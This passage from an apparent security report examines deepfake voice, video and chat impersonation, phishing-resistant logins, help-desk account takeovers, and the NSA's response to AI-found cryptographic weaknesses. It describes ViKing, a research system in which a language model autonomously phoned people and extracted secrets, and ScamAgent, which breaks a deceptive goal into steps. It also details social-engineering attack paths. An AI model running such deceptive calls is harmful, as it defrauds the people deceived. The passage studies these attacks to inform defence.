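Here the hit rate is the share of fake clips called fake, the false-alarm rate is the share of genuine clips called fake, and *z* converts each percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who only guesses scores 0. On the pooled figures, *d*′ fell from 1.21 in 2021 to 0.92 in 2026. Some of that fall may be due to a change in the clips, since the newer game took part of its genuine speech from collections that did not exist in 2021.

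The average detection rate for fakes was stable, but rates differed widely between voice systems. Players caught 75% to 77% of the fakes from some types of system but only 61.3% of those from commercial services, almost exactly the rate Barrington and colleagues found with commercial clones. An impersonator would presumably choose the more convincing tools.

Players did slightly better with practice, getting 67% right in their first five rounds and 71% after more than fifteen, though this may be because weaker players stopped sooner. They also learned the right answer after every clip, which a custodian almost never does after a call. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports a laboratory experiment in which brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to fake voices but did not help the listeners identify them.

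Warning people about an attack did not clearly help them detect synthetic speech. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) asked 47 people to mark the passages in recordings that sounded artificial. They told some participants that a malicious group was targeting the platform and others that they were evaluating a promising new technology. The warning had no overall effect on accuracy. Participants did worse than chance on fully synthetic speech, but the scoring was strict. A listener who marked only one sentence in a synthetic clip was scored as missing the rest, though one suspicious sentence would be reason enough to hang up.

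### Fake voices in scam calls

Most listening studies use neutral sentences, but real scam calls are about things like a blocked bank account or an unpaid tax bill. For *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) wrote four short telephone-scam scripts and had both synthetic voices and human speakers read them. The 22 participants classified 37.5% of the 16 clips correctly, which is worse than guessing. Most of them took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI.

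Participants relied on pauses, filler words and emotion to recognise a human, and synthetic speech can now include all of these. The experiment does not establish that people now hear AI voices as more human than humans, because it used only two synthetic voices and two human speakers. The researchers had also written every "uh" and "um" into the script, and a person reading out a scripted hesitation can easily sound artificial. The voices were generic, so the experiment did not test whether people can recognise a colleague.

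Clips are also easier to study than live calls, in which the caller can respond to doubts. For *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) built ViKing, a system that used a language model, synthetic speech and a telephone line to hold whole conversations without human help. It called 240 people playing employees of an invented company, and 52% disclosed sensitive information. The rate was 77% among participants who received no warning and 33% among those who received the strongest one. Each success cost $0.50 to $1.16.

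The participants were giving away a fictional company's secrets, so real employees might be more careful. But warnings seem to have helped far more here than in Erscoi and Kinnunen's experiment, probably because they concerned a different decision. A person can refuse to give out a password without knowing whether the caller is a machine.

ViKing is now an old system, built on OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and stock voices. Bhatti and colleagues describe a successor, ScamAgent, which tracks longer conversations and breaks a deceptive goal into smaller steps. Barrington and colleagues suggested that listeners ask open-ended questions to expose a clone, because people found unscripted speech easier to judge. That may still help, but 68% of ViKing's participants already found their conversations realistic.

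### A meeting full of fake colleagues

In mid-January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong finance department of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in the UK. The message was about a secret transaction, according to the police account in the South China Morning Post. The employee was suspicious, but a video call with the supposed finance chief and several other people reassured him because they looked and sounded like colleagues he knew, Dezeen reports.

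Everyone on the video call except the employee was fake. A police superintendent told Hong Kong Free Press (2024) that the fraudsters had taken video and audio of the real people from YouTube. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about $25.6 million). He discovered the fraud when he contacted headquarters, and the police received a report on 29 January. The company's name, Arup, became public in May, when Fortune (2024) covered the case.

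The employee was right to doubt the message, but the video call removed his doubts. Seeing several familiar faces probably felt like having several people confirm the request, but they were no stronger evidence than one face, because the same fraudsters had produced them all. Contacting headquarters was an out-of-band check that exposed the fraud, but he did it only after sending the money.

In a similar case, US prosecutors charged three people in autumn 2026 over a scheme that allegedly used AI to impersonate executives and lawyers (Woollacott, 2026, *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud*). According to *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer* (Heaton, 2026), a fake chief executive would tell an employee about a confidential deal, and a fake lawyer would then call with the bank details. Prosecutors put the losses between 2024 and 2026 at about $129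 million. None of the three has been convicted on these charges.

The secrecy of the deal gave employees a reason not to check with anyone. Brinsa's *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* describes a handwritten script, quoted in the indictment, with an answer for employees who asked whether anyone else had signed the confidentiality agreement. The fake lawyer would say that the boss had expected the question and that nobody else had signed yet. In an attempted theft of about $2.85 million at a New York investment bank, an employee authorised a payment. The back office stopped it, and this safeguard did not depend on the employee recognising the fake.

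Experiments suggest that a moving face gives people some evidence of whether a video is real, but not enough to judge reliably. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), participants correctly identified 72% of fake videos and 79% of real ones, and they were equally confident about both. Photographs provide even less evidence. In many of the studies that *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviews, untrained people identified high-quality fake faces little better than chance. A help desk that asks callers to show their faces therefore gets weaker evidence than its staff may think.

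Nobody knows how common AI impersonation calls are. In a survey by the research firm Gartner, 41% of security chiefs reported phone attempts in the past year and 36% reported video attempts (Kobie, 2026, *Nearly half of CISOs have been hit by AI deepfake voice calls*). Gartner's *Why CIOs Can’t Ignore the Rising Tide of Deepfake Attacks* (2025) gives similar figures of 43% and 37%. The surveys count companies that noticed and reported at least one attempt. They don't measure how many attempts there were or how many succeeded, and the most convincing fakes are the least likely to be counted.

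### Can friends recognise each other's writing?

Some custodians receive requests by chat, where they can judge who is writing only by the sender's style and knowledge. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of judgment in *Who are you?* with the Personal Imitation Game. An interrogator chats for up to ten minutes with two players, one whom the interrogator knows and one pretending to be that person, and has to pick the real one.

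The researchers first ran the game without AI, with ten groups of three people who knew each other well. Interrogators were right in 17 of 30 rounds, so even friends could not reliably recognise one another from a short chat.

The researchers then built an AI imitation of the study's lead author from an archive of about 434,000 messages, a personality test, a description of his writing style and a short autobiography. Twenty of his friends took part without knowing that an AI was involved. Interrogators chose the AI over a friend imitating the author in 7 of 10 rounds, but chose the author himself over the AI in 13 of 20.

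Wellyanto and colleagues state that neither result differs from chance at this sample size. Interrogators would have needed to pick the real author in 15 of 20 rounds to do clearly better than guessing. The AI may still have been distinguishable from him, since the 95% confidence interval for their success rate runs from 43% to 82%. The experiment also imitated only one person, using a Gemini model now several generations old.

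A smaller experiment suggests that people who know the target still have some advantage. In the *Individual Turing Test* (2026), five strangers found AI-written replies at least as plausible as a person's real ones, but seven acquaintances clearly preferred the real replies. However, the acquaintances were choosing between individual replies, not holding a live conversation.

The friends who identified the AI in the Personal Imitation Game often noticed that it overdid the author's habits, repeating his phrases and emojis. One pointed out that the real author would have pushed back when called incompetent. Another recognised the author because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party. The AI saw that message too, but did not pick up on it.

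The rules made recognition harder than it needs to be in real life. The researchers banned personal questions, such as what the interrogator had given the real person for their last birthday, because they would have made the game too easy. A custodian can ask such questions, but an attacker who has broken into Anna's email can look up many of the answers, and a better model could find them in seconds.

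### What should a custodian rely on?

A familiar voice or face should no longer be enough to grant access. It is too weak as evidence that the caller isn't a clone, particularly when one successful call could give an attacker a new credential or a large payment. Writing style is even weaker evidence, since friends in a game struggled to recognise each other by it even when every player was human.

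Shared knowledge can still help people tell a colleague from an impostor, but only if the impostor is unlikely to have it. A date of birth or the name of a current project is a poor test, and a phrase that two colleagues agreed on in person and never wrote down is a much better one. Even that can fail if an attacker first calls Anna, pretends to be the custodian and asks her for the phrase. The ViKing results suggest that some people would give it away.

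A custodian can still use their familiarity with a colleague as a reason to refuse a request. If the caller does not sound like Anna, or asks for something Anna would never ask for, the custodian should stop and check. But the custodian should not treat the absence of such doubts as proof that the caller is Anna.

Asking custodians to listen harder for fakes would also make them suspect genuine callers. Suppose a help desk receives 1,000 calls, one of them from a clone, and its agents judge voices as well as the players in Müller and Choong's game. They would wrongly suspect about 359 genuine callers and still have a 29% chance of missing the clone. In practice, agents who expect few fakes would suspect fewer people but miss more clones. Müller and Choong's automatic detector was right 94.5% of the time. If it made errors equally often on genuine speech, it would still flag about 55 genuine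 callers. Detectors also often do worse on voice systems that were not in their training data.

Some of those callers would lose only a few minutes, but others might be locked out of their accounts during an emergency or fail to convince an engineer that a fault is real. Attackers could also exploit the distrust by telling an employee that a colleague's genuine warning is a deepfake. Agents who find that nearly every suspicious caller is genuine will probably stop taking their suspicions seriously.

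A company can avoid most of this by giving every caller who asks for access the same out-of-band check, however convincing they sound. Genuine callers then have to wait for a call back on the number already on file, but nobody has to decide whether a voice is real.

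## Which cryptographic protections hold when the user is deceived?

Calling back a number on file works because the custodian no longer has to judge a voice. Some cryptographic protocols also remove the need for the user's judgement. With a passkey, an employee who is completely fooled by a false login page still has no credential to give it. Many companies introduced one-time codes to stop password theft, but an employee can still be tricked into entering a code on a false page.

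### A code and a passkey, message by message

Suppose an employee has an account at bank.example, and an attacker hosts a convincing copy of its login page at bank-login.example. The fake site forwards whatever the employee types to the real bank and shows the employee the bank's prompts.

The employee's codes come from an app that shares a secret key *K* with the bank. The app computes a six-digit code from *K* and the current time *t*, usually in steps of 30 seconds:

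code = *f*(*K*, *t*)

The login then goes like this:

1. The employee types a name and password into the false page, which forwards them to the bank.
2. The bank finds the password correct and asks for a code.
3. The false page shows the same request, and the employee types in the code from the app.
4. The false page forwards the code while it is still valid. The bank accepts it and returns a session token, which the attacker keeps.

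The code was correct, recent and unused, so the bank had no reason to refuse it. The function *f* doesn't take into account where the employee types the code, so a relayed code looks the same as one typed on the bank's own page. The attacker doesn't need a website if the employee will read the code to a caller. Codes sent by text message have the same weakness.

Passkeys follow WebAuthn, a specification from the web standards body W3C. At enrolment, the employee's device creates a pair of keys for bank.example. It keeps the private key, which makes signatures, and gives the bank the public key, which can only check them. Later logins have different steps from those above:

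1. The bank sends a challenge, a fresh random number. W3C recommends at least 16 bytes, so that nobody can guess it.
2. The browser checks that the page asking for the passkey belongs to bank.example, and records the challenge together with the page's real address.
3. The device finds its key for bank.example, asks the employee for a fingerprint or PIN, and signs.
4. The bank checks the signature, the challenge and the address.

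Slightly simplified, the device computes

signature = Sign(private key, H(site) ‖ flags ‖ H(challenge, address))

where H is a hash function, which condenses data into a short fingerprint, and ‖ joins two pieces of data. The flags record whether the user confirmed the login.

The false site can still fetch a genuine challenge from the bank and pass it on. If it then requests the bank.example passkey, the browser refuses because the page has a different address. If it requests a passkey for its own address, the device has none. Even if the employee had created one there, it would use a different key and the signature would cover the wrong site. Replaying an earlier login fails because the challenge has changed. Even a cooperative employee can't help the attacker, since there is no code to read out and no button that overrides the browser's check.

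Under guideline SP 800-63B-4 from NIST, the US standards institute, a login is phishing-resistant only if its protocol keeps secrets and valid responses from an impostor without relying on the user's vigilance. No method in which a person copies a code by hand qualifies, because typing a code does not tie it to a particular site or connection.

The guarantee holds only if nobody can forge the signature, the bank controls its own web address, and the browser and device work correctly. A user who installs malicious software may break the last condition. But the protection against false login pages is very strong. If all the staff at Braunschweig had used only passkeys, such a page could not have obtained a working login from any of the 330 people who clicked on an AI-tailored email.

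### Ways around a passkey

An account with a passkey can still be phished if the site also accepts a password and a code, as many do. A fake login page can claim that passkeys are temporarily unavailable and ask for the password and code instead. NIST's middle assurance level requires sites to offer a phishing-resistant login but lets them keep weaker ones, and only the highest level requires that the phishing-resistant login be used. Knowing that a site supports passkeys is therefore little help in judging how safe an account is. The countermeasure is to disable the weaker methods for important accounts, preferably after the user has enrolled a second passkey, so that losing one phone doesn't lock them out.

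Attackers can also steal the session token. A relay cannot obtain one from a passkey login, but malware on the employee's laptop can copy one afterwards. Sites can limit the damage by ending sessions early (NIST allows at most 12 hours at its highest assurance level) and by requiring a new passkey signature before a payment or a change of security settings. They can also tie the session to a key in the laptop's hardware, which makes a copied token useless on another machine but does not stop an attacker who works through the infected laptop.

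An attacker who gets into an account for five minutes may enrol a device of their own. The new passkey is valid and keeps working after the employee changes the password. A site should therefore demand an existing passkey before it accepts another, and give new devices limited rights for the first few days. NIST also requires the site to notify the user of the new device. If passkeys synchronise through a cloud account, an attacker who takes over that account may obtain them too. NIST accepts synchronised passkeys at its middle assurance level but requires keys that cannot leave the device at its highest. The hardest case is an employee who has lost every enrolled device, because a member of staff may then have to judge whether the person asking for access is that employee.

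Finally, the user may approve something harmful at the genuine site. Large online services let people authorise other applications to read their mail or files. An employee may log in with a passkey, see a request from an attacker's application with a plausible name, and accept it. The application receives its own token, which does not depend on the passkey, so replacing the passkey does not cancel it. Attackers can also exploit the short codes that connect a television to an account, by deceiving a user into entering a code that connects the attacker's device. Companies can block this kind of device login where nobody needs it, regularly revoke old permissions, and let only administrators approve applications, although administrators can be deceived too.

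### Encrypted, but to whom?

End-to-end encryption lets only the devices in a conversation read its messages, so the company that carries them sees only unreadable data. This protects the content very well, but users still choose whom they message.

In March 2025 Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor of *The Atlantic*, reported that he had been reading a Signal group chat in which senior US officials discussed planned strikes on Yemen. One of them had added him by mistake. Signal had encrypted every message correctly and delivered it to everyone in the group, including Goldberg. An impostor who persuaded an official to add a new "colleague" would have had the same access, although nobody deceived the officials in this case.

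To write to Anna, the sender's app asks the company's server for her public key. A dishonest or compromised server could supply its own key instead, read each message, re-encrypt it with Anna's real key and pass it on without either side noticing. Key verification lets users detect this. Signal derives a 60-digit safety number from the two parties' keys, and if the server has substituted a key, the numbers on their screens will differ.

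Two people could once reasonably verify an encrypted chat by reading its security number aloud over the telephone, because each could recognise the other's voice. But with a cloned voice, an attacker in the middle of the call could read each person the number they expect. Scanning the code on each other's screens in person avoids this. Most people never do either, and the number also changes when somebody reinstalls the app or gets a new phone, so users learn to dismiss the warning that it has changed. Some services, including WhatsApp and Apple's iMessage, now keep a public log of keys that the apps can check automatically. This makes it hard for a server to show different keys to different people, and requires much less effort from the user.

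None of these checks helps if the account was never Anna's. An impostor's safety number will match, because the conversation is encrypted to the impostor's key. The user has to establish who owns the account another way, such as through a staff directory or at a meeting. An attacker may also trick a user into linking the attacker's computer to the user's account, after which the app encrypts a copy of each message for that computer. The simplest countermeasure is to check the list of linked devices occasionally.

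### What a signature proves

Cryptographers usually call a signature scheme secure if an attacker cannot forge a signature on a new message, even after asking the key's holder to sign any messages the attacker chooses and seeing the resulting signatures. A valid signature on one of those messages does not count as a forgery.

A signature scheme still meets this definition when the signer is deceived. If an attacker persuades a finance director to sign a harmful payment order, that order is one of the *m*ᵢ and the signature is genuine. It shows that somebody used this key on exactly these bytes. The definition does not cover whether the director read them, understood them or saw something else on the screen, and the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit exploited that gap.

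People easily read too much into the signature behind a browser's padlock. The padlock depends on a certificate, in which a certificate authority signs a statement that a particular key belongs to a particular web address. The owner of bank-login.example can get a certificate without lying, because they do control that address, but the authority doesn't vouch for their intentions.

A separate signing device can decode the message and display the payee and amount itself, so malicious software on the computer cannot change what the signer sees. The signer must still check the display and know who the payee should be. A fixed limit on what the key can authorise is stronger. If the system accepts only payments to approved payees and below a certain sum, it rejects any other order even when the signer has been deceived. For software, independent builders can compile the published source code and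 check that the result matches the program the publisher signed. This exposes a tampered build, but not a harmful change that a deceived reviewer has already let into the source.

### A true theorem about the wrong thing

A machine-checked proof can rule out whole classes of programming error. Suppose engineers prove that a file server admits only people on its access list *L*:

for every request *r*, if the server grants *r*, then user(*r*) ∈ *L*

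The theorem still holds if an attacker phones the administrator, poses as a new contractor and gets added to the list, because the proof covers every possible list, including one with the attacker on it. But the proof covers only the program that the engineers analysed. If the administrator downloads a doctored copy from a fake site, the theorem is still true of the original program but does not apply to the copy the company is running.

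People can also misjudge what a proof establishes. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, discusses proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. These proofs are highly sensitive to how the theorem is formulated, and checking the formulation often takes a human expert. The post contrasts them with an attack that recovers secret keys within hours, which anyone can test by running the code. If a theorem is formulated slightly wrong, its proof can still pass the computer's check with no visible sign of the error. As AI makes proofs easier to produce, reviewing their statements will probably become a larger share of the remaining work, and an attacker could exploit a reviewer who checks only that the computer accepted the proof.

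As ordinary countermeasures, somebody other than the author should read the theorem and its assumptions, and the installer should check that the program is the one the proof covers. Engineers can also prove properties of the configuration, for instance that no account outside the company can read the payroll files. The software would then reject the false contractor's entry whatever the administrator believed, unless the attacker also persuaded somebody to change the rule.

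### Where the mathematics is conditional

Passkeys, encrypted messages and signatures all rely on nobody being able to work out a private key from the public one. This depends on certain mathematical problems being hard, and *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) explains that how hard they are remains an open question. Of the two main families of public-key cryptography, RSA fails if someone finds a fast way to factor large numbers, and elliptic-curve cryptography fails if someone can efficiently undo a kind of repeated addition of points on a curve.

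According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), rumours that AI was close to settling P versus NP, a question about which problems computers can solve quickly, fed the alarm about encryption in late November. Even a proof that P and NP differ would not have shown that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography are secure, because the mathematical problems they rely on could still turn out to be easy.

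Researchers have begun to use AI models to test these assumptions. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that researchers found in July using Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other improved on known attacks against AES, the most widely used cipher for bulk data, but only in versions with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one. Neither attack affected any system in production.

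On 30 November Anthropic published a further result about lattices, the mathematical structures behind NIST's new post-quantum standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The company saw no practical break but became "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run, according to Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). The cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser writes that the attack would need an astronomically large quantum computer and does not improve on known attacks by ordinary computers against mainstream lattice schemes (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026).

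The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and are withholding their methods and the dates of discovery. On 2 December, the NSA, the US agency for code-breaking and electronic intelligence, and two other government bodies confirmed that the discoveries affect some cryptography in current use, but saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it.

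Nobody with official knowledge has named the affected algorithms. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, points out that neither the companies nor the government has disclosed whether the findings break the algorithms or merely weaken the assumptions behind them. Outsiders have tried to work out the answers from the NSA's advice to its most sensitive users. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", while RSA and a larger curve might serve as a stopgap. Hurst is less sure, because the NSA already preferred the larger curve and long RSA keys in earlier guidance and would probably have listed them regardless of the findings. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, note that the new guidance lists algorithms for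 operators to remove but does not describe them as broken, and that none of them is approved for the systems it covers anyway.

Soghoian (2026) reports in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256, a very common 256-bit curve, was broken. Schneier added that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. The best published attack on such a curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, or about 11 trillion years on an imaginary machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second. A new attack that needed 2¹⁰⁰ steps would be a sensational break to cryptographers but would still take 40,000 years, whereas one that needed 2⁸⁰ would take two weeks. The public evidence does not show where on this scale the secret findings lie, or whether they concern P-256 at all.

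### The request to pause

The New York Times reported on 3 December that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused cryptography research at the NSA's request. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News, cites two anonymous sources as saying Google had done the same. The sources also told Reuters that the NSA is considering security clearances for people who do such work, a first look at significant findings, and limits on what customers can do with commercial models. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reports the request but says it is unclear whether every company complied. He writes that the labs have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could if they devoted enough computing power to it.

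Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention a pause in their joint statement. They defended testing as the way defenders gain time, and cited Goldwasser in support. She accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing a discovery that threatens systems in use, but objects to slowing the research itself, because nobody can confine mathematics to one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, but her argument doesn't depend on it. The timing also supports her argument. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic lost nearly two months to the pause, and mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. On those figures, the pause has used up about two thirds of the lead.

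The case for the NSA is that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the work. Keeping an unpublished attack secret depends on the people who have access to it, and they can be deceived like anyone else. That is a good reason to limit who sees a finding and to store it carefully, but a weaker reason to stop looking for flaws in the mathematics, since anyone could find them.

### If a curve did fail

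Most passkeys sign with P-256. A practical attack on P-256 would let someone compute a user's private key from the public key that a website stores, then log in without deceiving anyone. A stolen database of public keys, which is almost useless to attackers today, would be enough to log in to those users' accounts.

Messages face a different danger because adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, as the NSA warns in a press release quoted in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026). A site can stop accepting an old passkey, but nobody can re-encrypt a message that an eavesdropper has already copied. Signal and iMessage therefore combine an elliptic curve with a post-quantum scheme when they set up a conversation, so that reading a recorded message should require breaking both. The combination also addresses Schneier's worry that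 the post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new.

Replacing the signature algorithm behind passkeys would create openings for deception. WebAuthn allows other algorithms, but each existing passkey is tied to its own key, so users would have to enrol new ones. Millions of people would receive genuine messages telling them to renew their security immediately, and phishing messages could imitate these. Soghoian worries that panic will lead to a hurried upgrade without the years of planning that preceded the year 2000. Sites can reduce the risk by asking for the new passkey only after an ordinary login, and by starting while the old signatures are still trustworthy. Once those signatures can't be trusted, sites could no longer rely on the old passkey to confirm who is enrolling the new one, and many users would have to prove their identity to a help desk.

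| Guarantee | Assumption it needs | Does deceiving the user break it? | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time code: only the holder of the app or phone can log in | The user gives the code only to the genuine site | Yes | The user types the code into a false page or reads it to a caller |
| Passkey: a false site receives nothing it can use | Unforgeable signatures, a sound browser and device, a site that controls its address | No, unless the deception compromises the device | Malicious software that the user installs |
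| Whole account with a passkey: only the owner has access | No weaker login, safe sessions and enrolment, careful approvals | Yes | Fallback to a code, a copied session, an attacker's device, a malicious application |
| End-to-end encryption: only the devices in the conversation can read the messages | Hard mathematics, genuine keys, sound devices | Not the encryption, but the messages may go to the wrong person | An impostor's account, an unverified key, a linked device |
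| Digital signature: this key signed this message | Hard mathematics, a private key that stays secret | No, but the holder may not have meant to sign it | A false description of what the holder is signing |
| Machine-checked proof: the program has the stated property | A correct statement, sound tools, the same program installed | No, but the property may not protect the user | A harmful setting, a doctored copy, a misleading theorem |

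## Why do help desks and account recovery undo strong logins?

Account recovery has to work for someone who has lost the strong credential, so it must rely on other evidence, such as what the caller knows, who vouches for them, what they look like or which phone they answer. This evidence is nearly always weaker than a passkey, since many people may know an employee's staff number, date of birth and manager.

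An impersonator can bypass the login page by asking the help desk to reset the account, so passkeys alone don't prevent a takeover if staff don't carefully check who is asking.

Help desks also get one-sided feedback, because employees complain immediately when an agent wrongly refuses them, while impostors don't report an agent who wrongly helps them. An agent can therefore be far too lenient for years and get only good reviews.

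Two older cases show how much this can cost. In August 2023 an intruder got into the network of Clorox, the American bleach maker. Clorox later sued Cognizant, which ran its help desk, alleging that agents had given a caller passwords and reset login factors without checking who was calling. Clorox put its losses at about $380 million. Cognizant disputes responsibility and says Clorox hired it for narrow help-desk services, not cybersecurity. In April 2025 attackers got into the systems of the British retailer Marks and Spencer through an impersonation that also involved a third party, its chairman told Parliament. The company stopped taking online orders for more than six weeks and expected to lose about £300 million in operating profit, before insurance and other savings. Reporters have linked both attacks to Scattered Spider, a loose group of young hackers. Neither case is known to have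 involved AI.

### From a phone call to a new device

ShinyHunters is an extortion group whose name other criminals sometimes borrow. At the end of January, *Guidance from the Frontlines* (2026), by the Google-owned security firm Mandiant, described a significant expansion of attacks under that name. The attackers were after single sign-on accounts, which let an employee log in once to open the company's email, documents, customer records and other applications. Mandiant stressed that the attackers were not exploiting any flaw in the software.

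In the January calls, the attackers posed as IT staff and told employees to update their settings for multi-factor authentication (MFA), the extra login step after the password (The Hacker News, 2026). *Welcome to BlackFile* (Larsen, McLellan and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a call proceeds. The caller directs the employee to a fake login page with the company's name in its address. The employee enters a password and then gives a code or approval, thinking it is part of the setup, and the attacker relays both to the real site.

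The attacker then registers their own device in the account's security settings to keep access after the stolen session ends. Some crews do this within minutes, and one registered a device named "Pixel 10a" on several victims' accounts, according to IntelFusions' *Fake IT callers steal data from hospitals and law firms* (2026). Scripts then copy whatever the account can open, which came to over a million files in one of Larsen and colleagues' cases.

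Other attackers call the help desk and pose as the employee. An alert from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) reports that in several recent incidents, attackers persuaded support staff to reset MFA or enrol the attackers' devices. *Payroll pirates target help desks to siphon employee paychecks*, from Okta, which sells login systems, describes a group that requests a password reset in a real employee's name, tries to enrol its own authenticator and then targets the payroll system. Okta notes that Scattered Spider also targets help-desk workers by phone. These calls are more dangerous for companies that use passkeys, because a help-desk agent can remove a passkey that the employee could never have given away.

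Attackers have even used the move to passkeys as a pretext. The callers Larsen and colleagues describe often told employees that they had to switch to passkeys, which also gave the employees an innocent explanation for any security alerts during the call. The callers often rang personal mobile phones, which the company's security tools could not monitor. SecurityWeek's *Vishing Extortion Group UNC6671 Rebrands After Making Millions* (2026) reports that they have more recently made their calls appear to come from the real help desk's number. A company that is introducing passkeys can easily weaken this pretext by announcing beforehand that nobody will phone about the switch.

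The thefts also supply material for later calls. Mandiant warns that ShinyHunters already has employee numbers, US social security numbers and managers' names from earlier breaches, so a help desk agent should never accept these alone as proof of identity. Larsen and colleagues reproduce a typical ransom note in which the attackers claim to have copied the whole staff directory, including mobile numbers, job titles and who reports to whom. If a help desk identifies callers by such facts, each breach that exposes them makes its callers easier to impersonate, even when the breach is at another company.

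The attacks accelerated sharply around August, according to IntelFusions' summary of *Dialing for Data* (2026), a report by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Healthcare organisations overtook financial firms as the main targets in September. The attackers sometimes returned to a company weeks after a failed attempt, so a company is still at risk after one alert employee stops them.

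It is often unclear which group is behind a call. Larsen and colleagues judge that the BlackFile group operates independently of ShinyHunters, although it used the ShinyHunters name at least once to make its threats more believable. Police have arrested suspected ShinyHunters members, but in late November a new leak site announced the group's return. Nobody had verified that claim when Ofonagoro (2026) reported it in *ShinyHunters Return Claim Surfaces on New Leak Site*. Attribution hardly matters to defenders, because all these groups use much the same methods.

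### Mostly human callers

People seem to have made most of these calls. Larsen and colleagues state that BlackFile typically hired its callers. The Canadian alert describes the calls in detail without mentioning AI. Automation appears mainly after the login, in the scripts that search and copy files.

The evidence that attackers use AI voices is weaker. In August attackers called staff at several large hedge funds, including Point72, Two Sigma and Citadel. *Major hedge funds targeted in wave of attempted cyberattacks* (Parmar, Burton and Natarajan, 2026) cites unnamed people who said the attack involved vishing, which the article describes as using technology to mimic voices. This may be a loose definition of vishing and not a finding about these calls. The head of a firm that sells cybersecurity services to hedge funds told the reporters that attackers who could once target 50 organisations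 can now target 1,000, but gave no data. Randall (2026), in *How AI is enabling voice-based hacking attacks to become riskier*, writes that AI is "supercharging" such calls. That article relies on a survey by a company that sells voice security, which asked organisations what they saw as a growing risk, not whether the callers they had dealt with were people or AI.

The attackers' income helps explain why they still use human callers. SecurityWeek reports that Google's analysts traced more than $10 million in ransom payments to the BlackFile group between January and May. In just over half of the cases they tracked, the final payment averaged $750,000. At the US average wage of $34.55 an hour, one such payment would buy about 21,700 hours of calling, or more than ten years of full-time work. A group with that income has little reason to replace a good caller with a cheaper machine. A caller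 posing as IT support also doesn't need a cloned voice, since few employees know what the help desk's staff sound like.

AI would matter more to attackers who want to call thousands of small firms that could never pay $750,000. Such calls already seem affordable, since an automated caller in the 2024 ViKing experiment obtained information for about a dollar per success. The 2026 campaigns relied on people to carry out the deception, so AI could still greatly increase the number of calls.

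### When the deception worked and the break-in didn't

On 22 August attackers called several employees of ReliaQuest, an American cybersecurity company, posing as a named member of its security staff. One employee typed a password into a false login page and approved the notification on their phone. According to ReliaQuest (2026), this gave the attackers a brief session on the dashboard from which employees open their applications, but every attempt to open one failed.

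They failed because ReliaQuest's device-trust rule lets its applications open only on computers the company manages. A managed computer can prove its status with a cryptographic certificate, which the employee cannot read out over the phone. The company then ended the session, cancelled the password and reset every login factor on the account.

Help Net Security's *ShinyHunters taunts ReliaQuest after its own employee falls for social engineering attack* reports that ShinyHunters posted screenshots and claimed a bigger success than ReliaQuest described. ReliaQuest has an obvious interest in the milder version. Health-ISAC, a body through which healthcare organisations share threat information, supports the company in *ShinyHunters-Linked Social Engineering and Identity-Targeting Campaign* and calls the extortion claims unsubstantiated. It adds that the attackers could not change the account's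 settings from an unmanaged device. If so, the rule also blocked the enrolment step that the other break-ins depended on.

A passkey would have stopped this attack earlier, at the fake page. But the device rule also helps when the attacker gets a valid login from the help desk, because the attacker still doesn't have a company laptop after an agent resets the password and removes the passkey.

The rule fails if the attacker can work through the employee's own laptop. *Seeking Counsel* (Reams, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a group that uses phone calls to gain remote access to computers at law firms. IntelFusions describes a malicious browser extension, named "Google Chrome", that lets its operators control the victim's browser. In both cases, the attacker's requests would come from a managed machine. Companies can reduce this risk by letting staff install only approved extensions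 and remote-access tools.

Device trust also creates a recovery path, because laptops break and new employees need them. Someone has to decide which machines count as managed and where to send replacements. An impersonator who persuades the IT department to mail a laptop to a new address has bypassed the device requirement, although this takes days and a delivery address, far more than a phone call requires. In ordinary use, the requirement inconveniences employees who want to read their email on their own computers.

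### Checking the person who calls

A callback is the simplest safeguard. Mandiant advises agents always to call back on a known good number before resetting a caller's password. An impersonator can get around this with a SIM swap, in which they persuade the phone company to move the number to another SIM card. This attacks the phone company's own recovery process, and Scattered Spider has used it (one member received a six-year sentence for SIM-swap thefts in November, according to IntelFusions). An impersonator can also change the number in the staff directory before calling, so agents shouldn't rely on a recently changed number.

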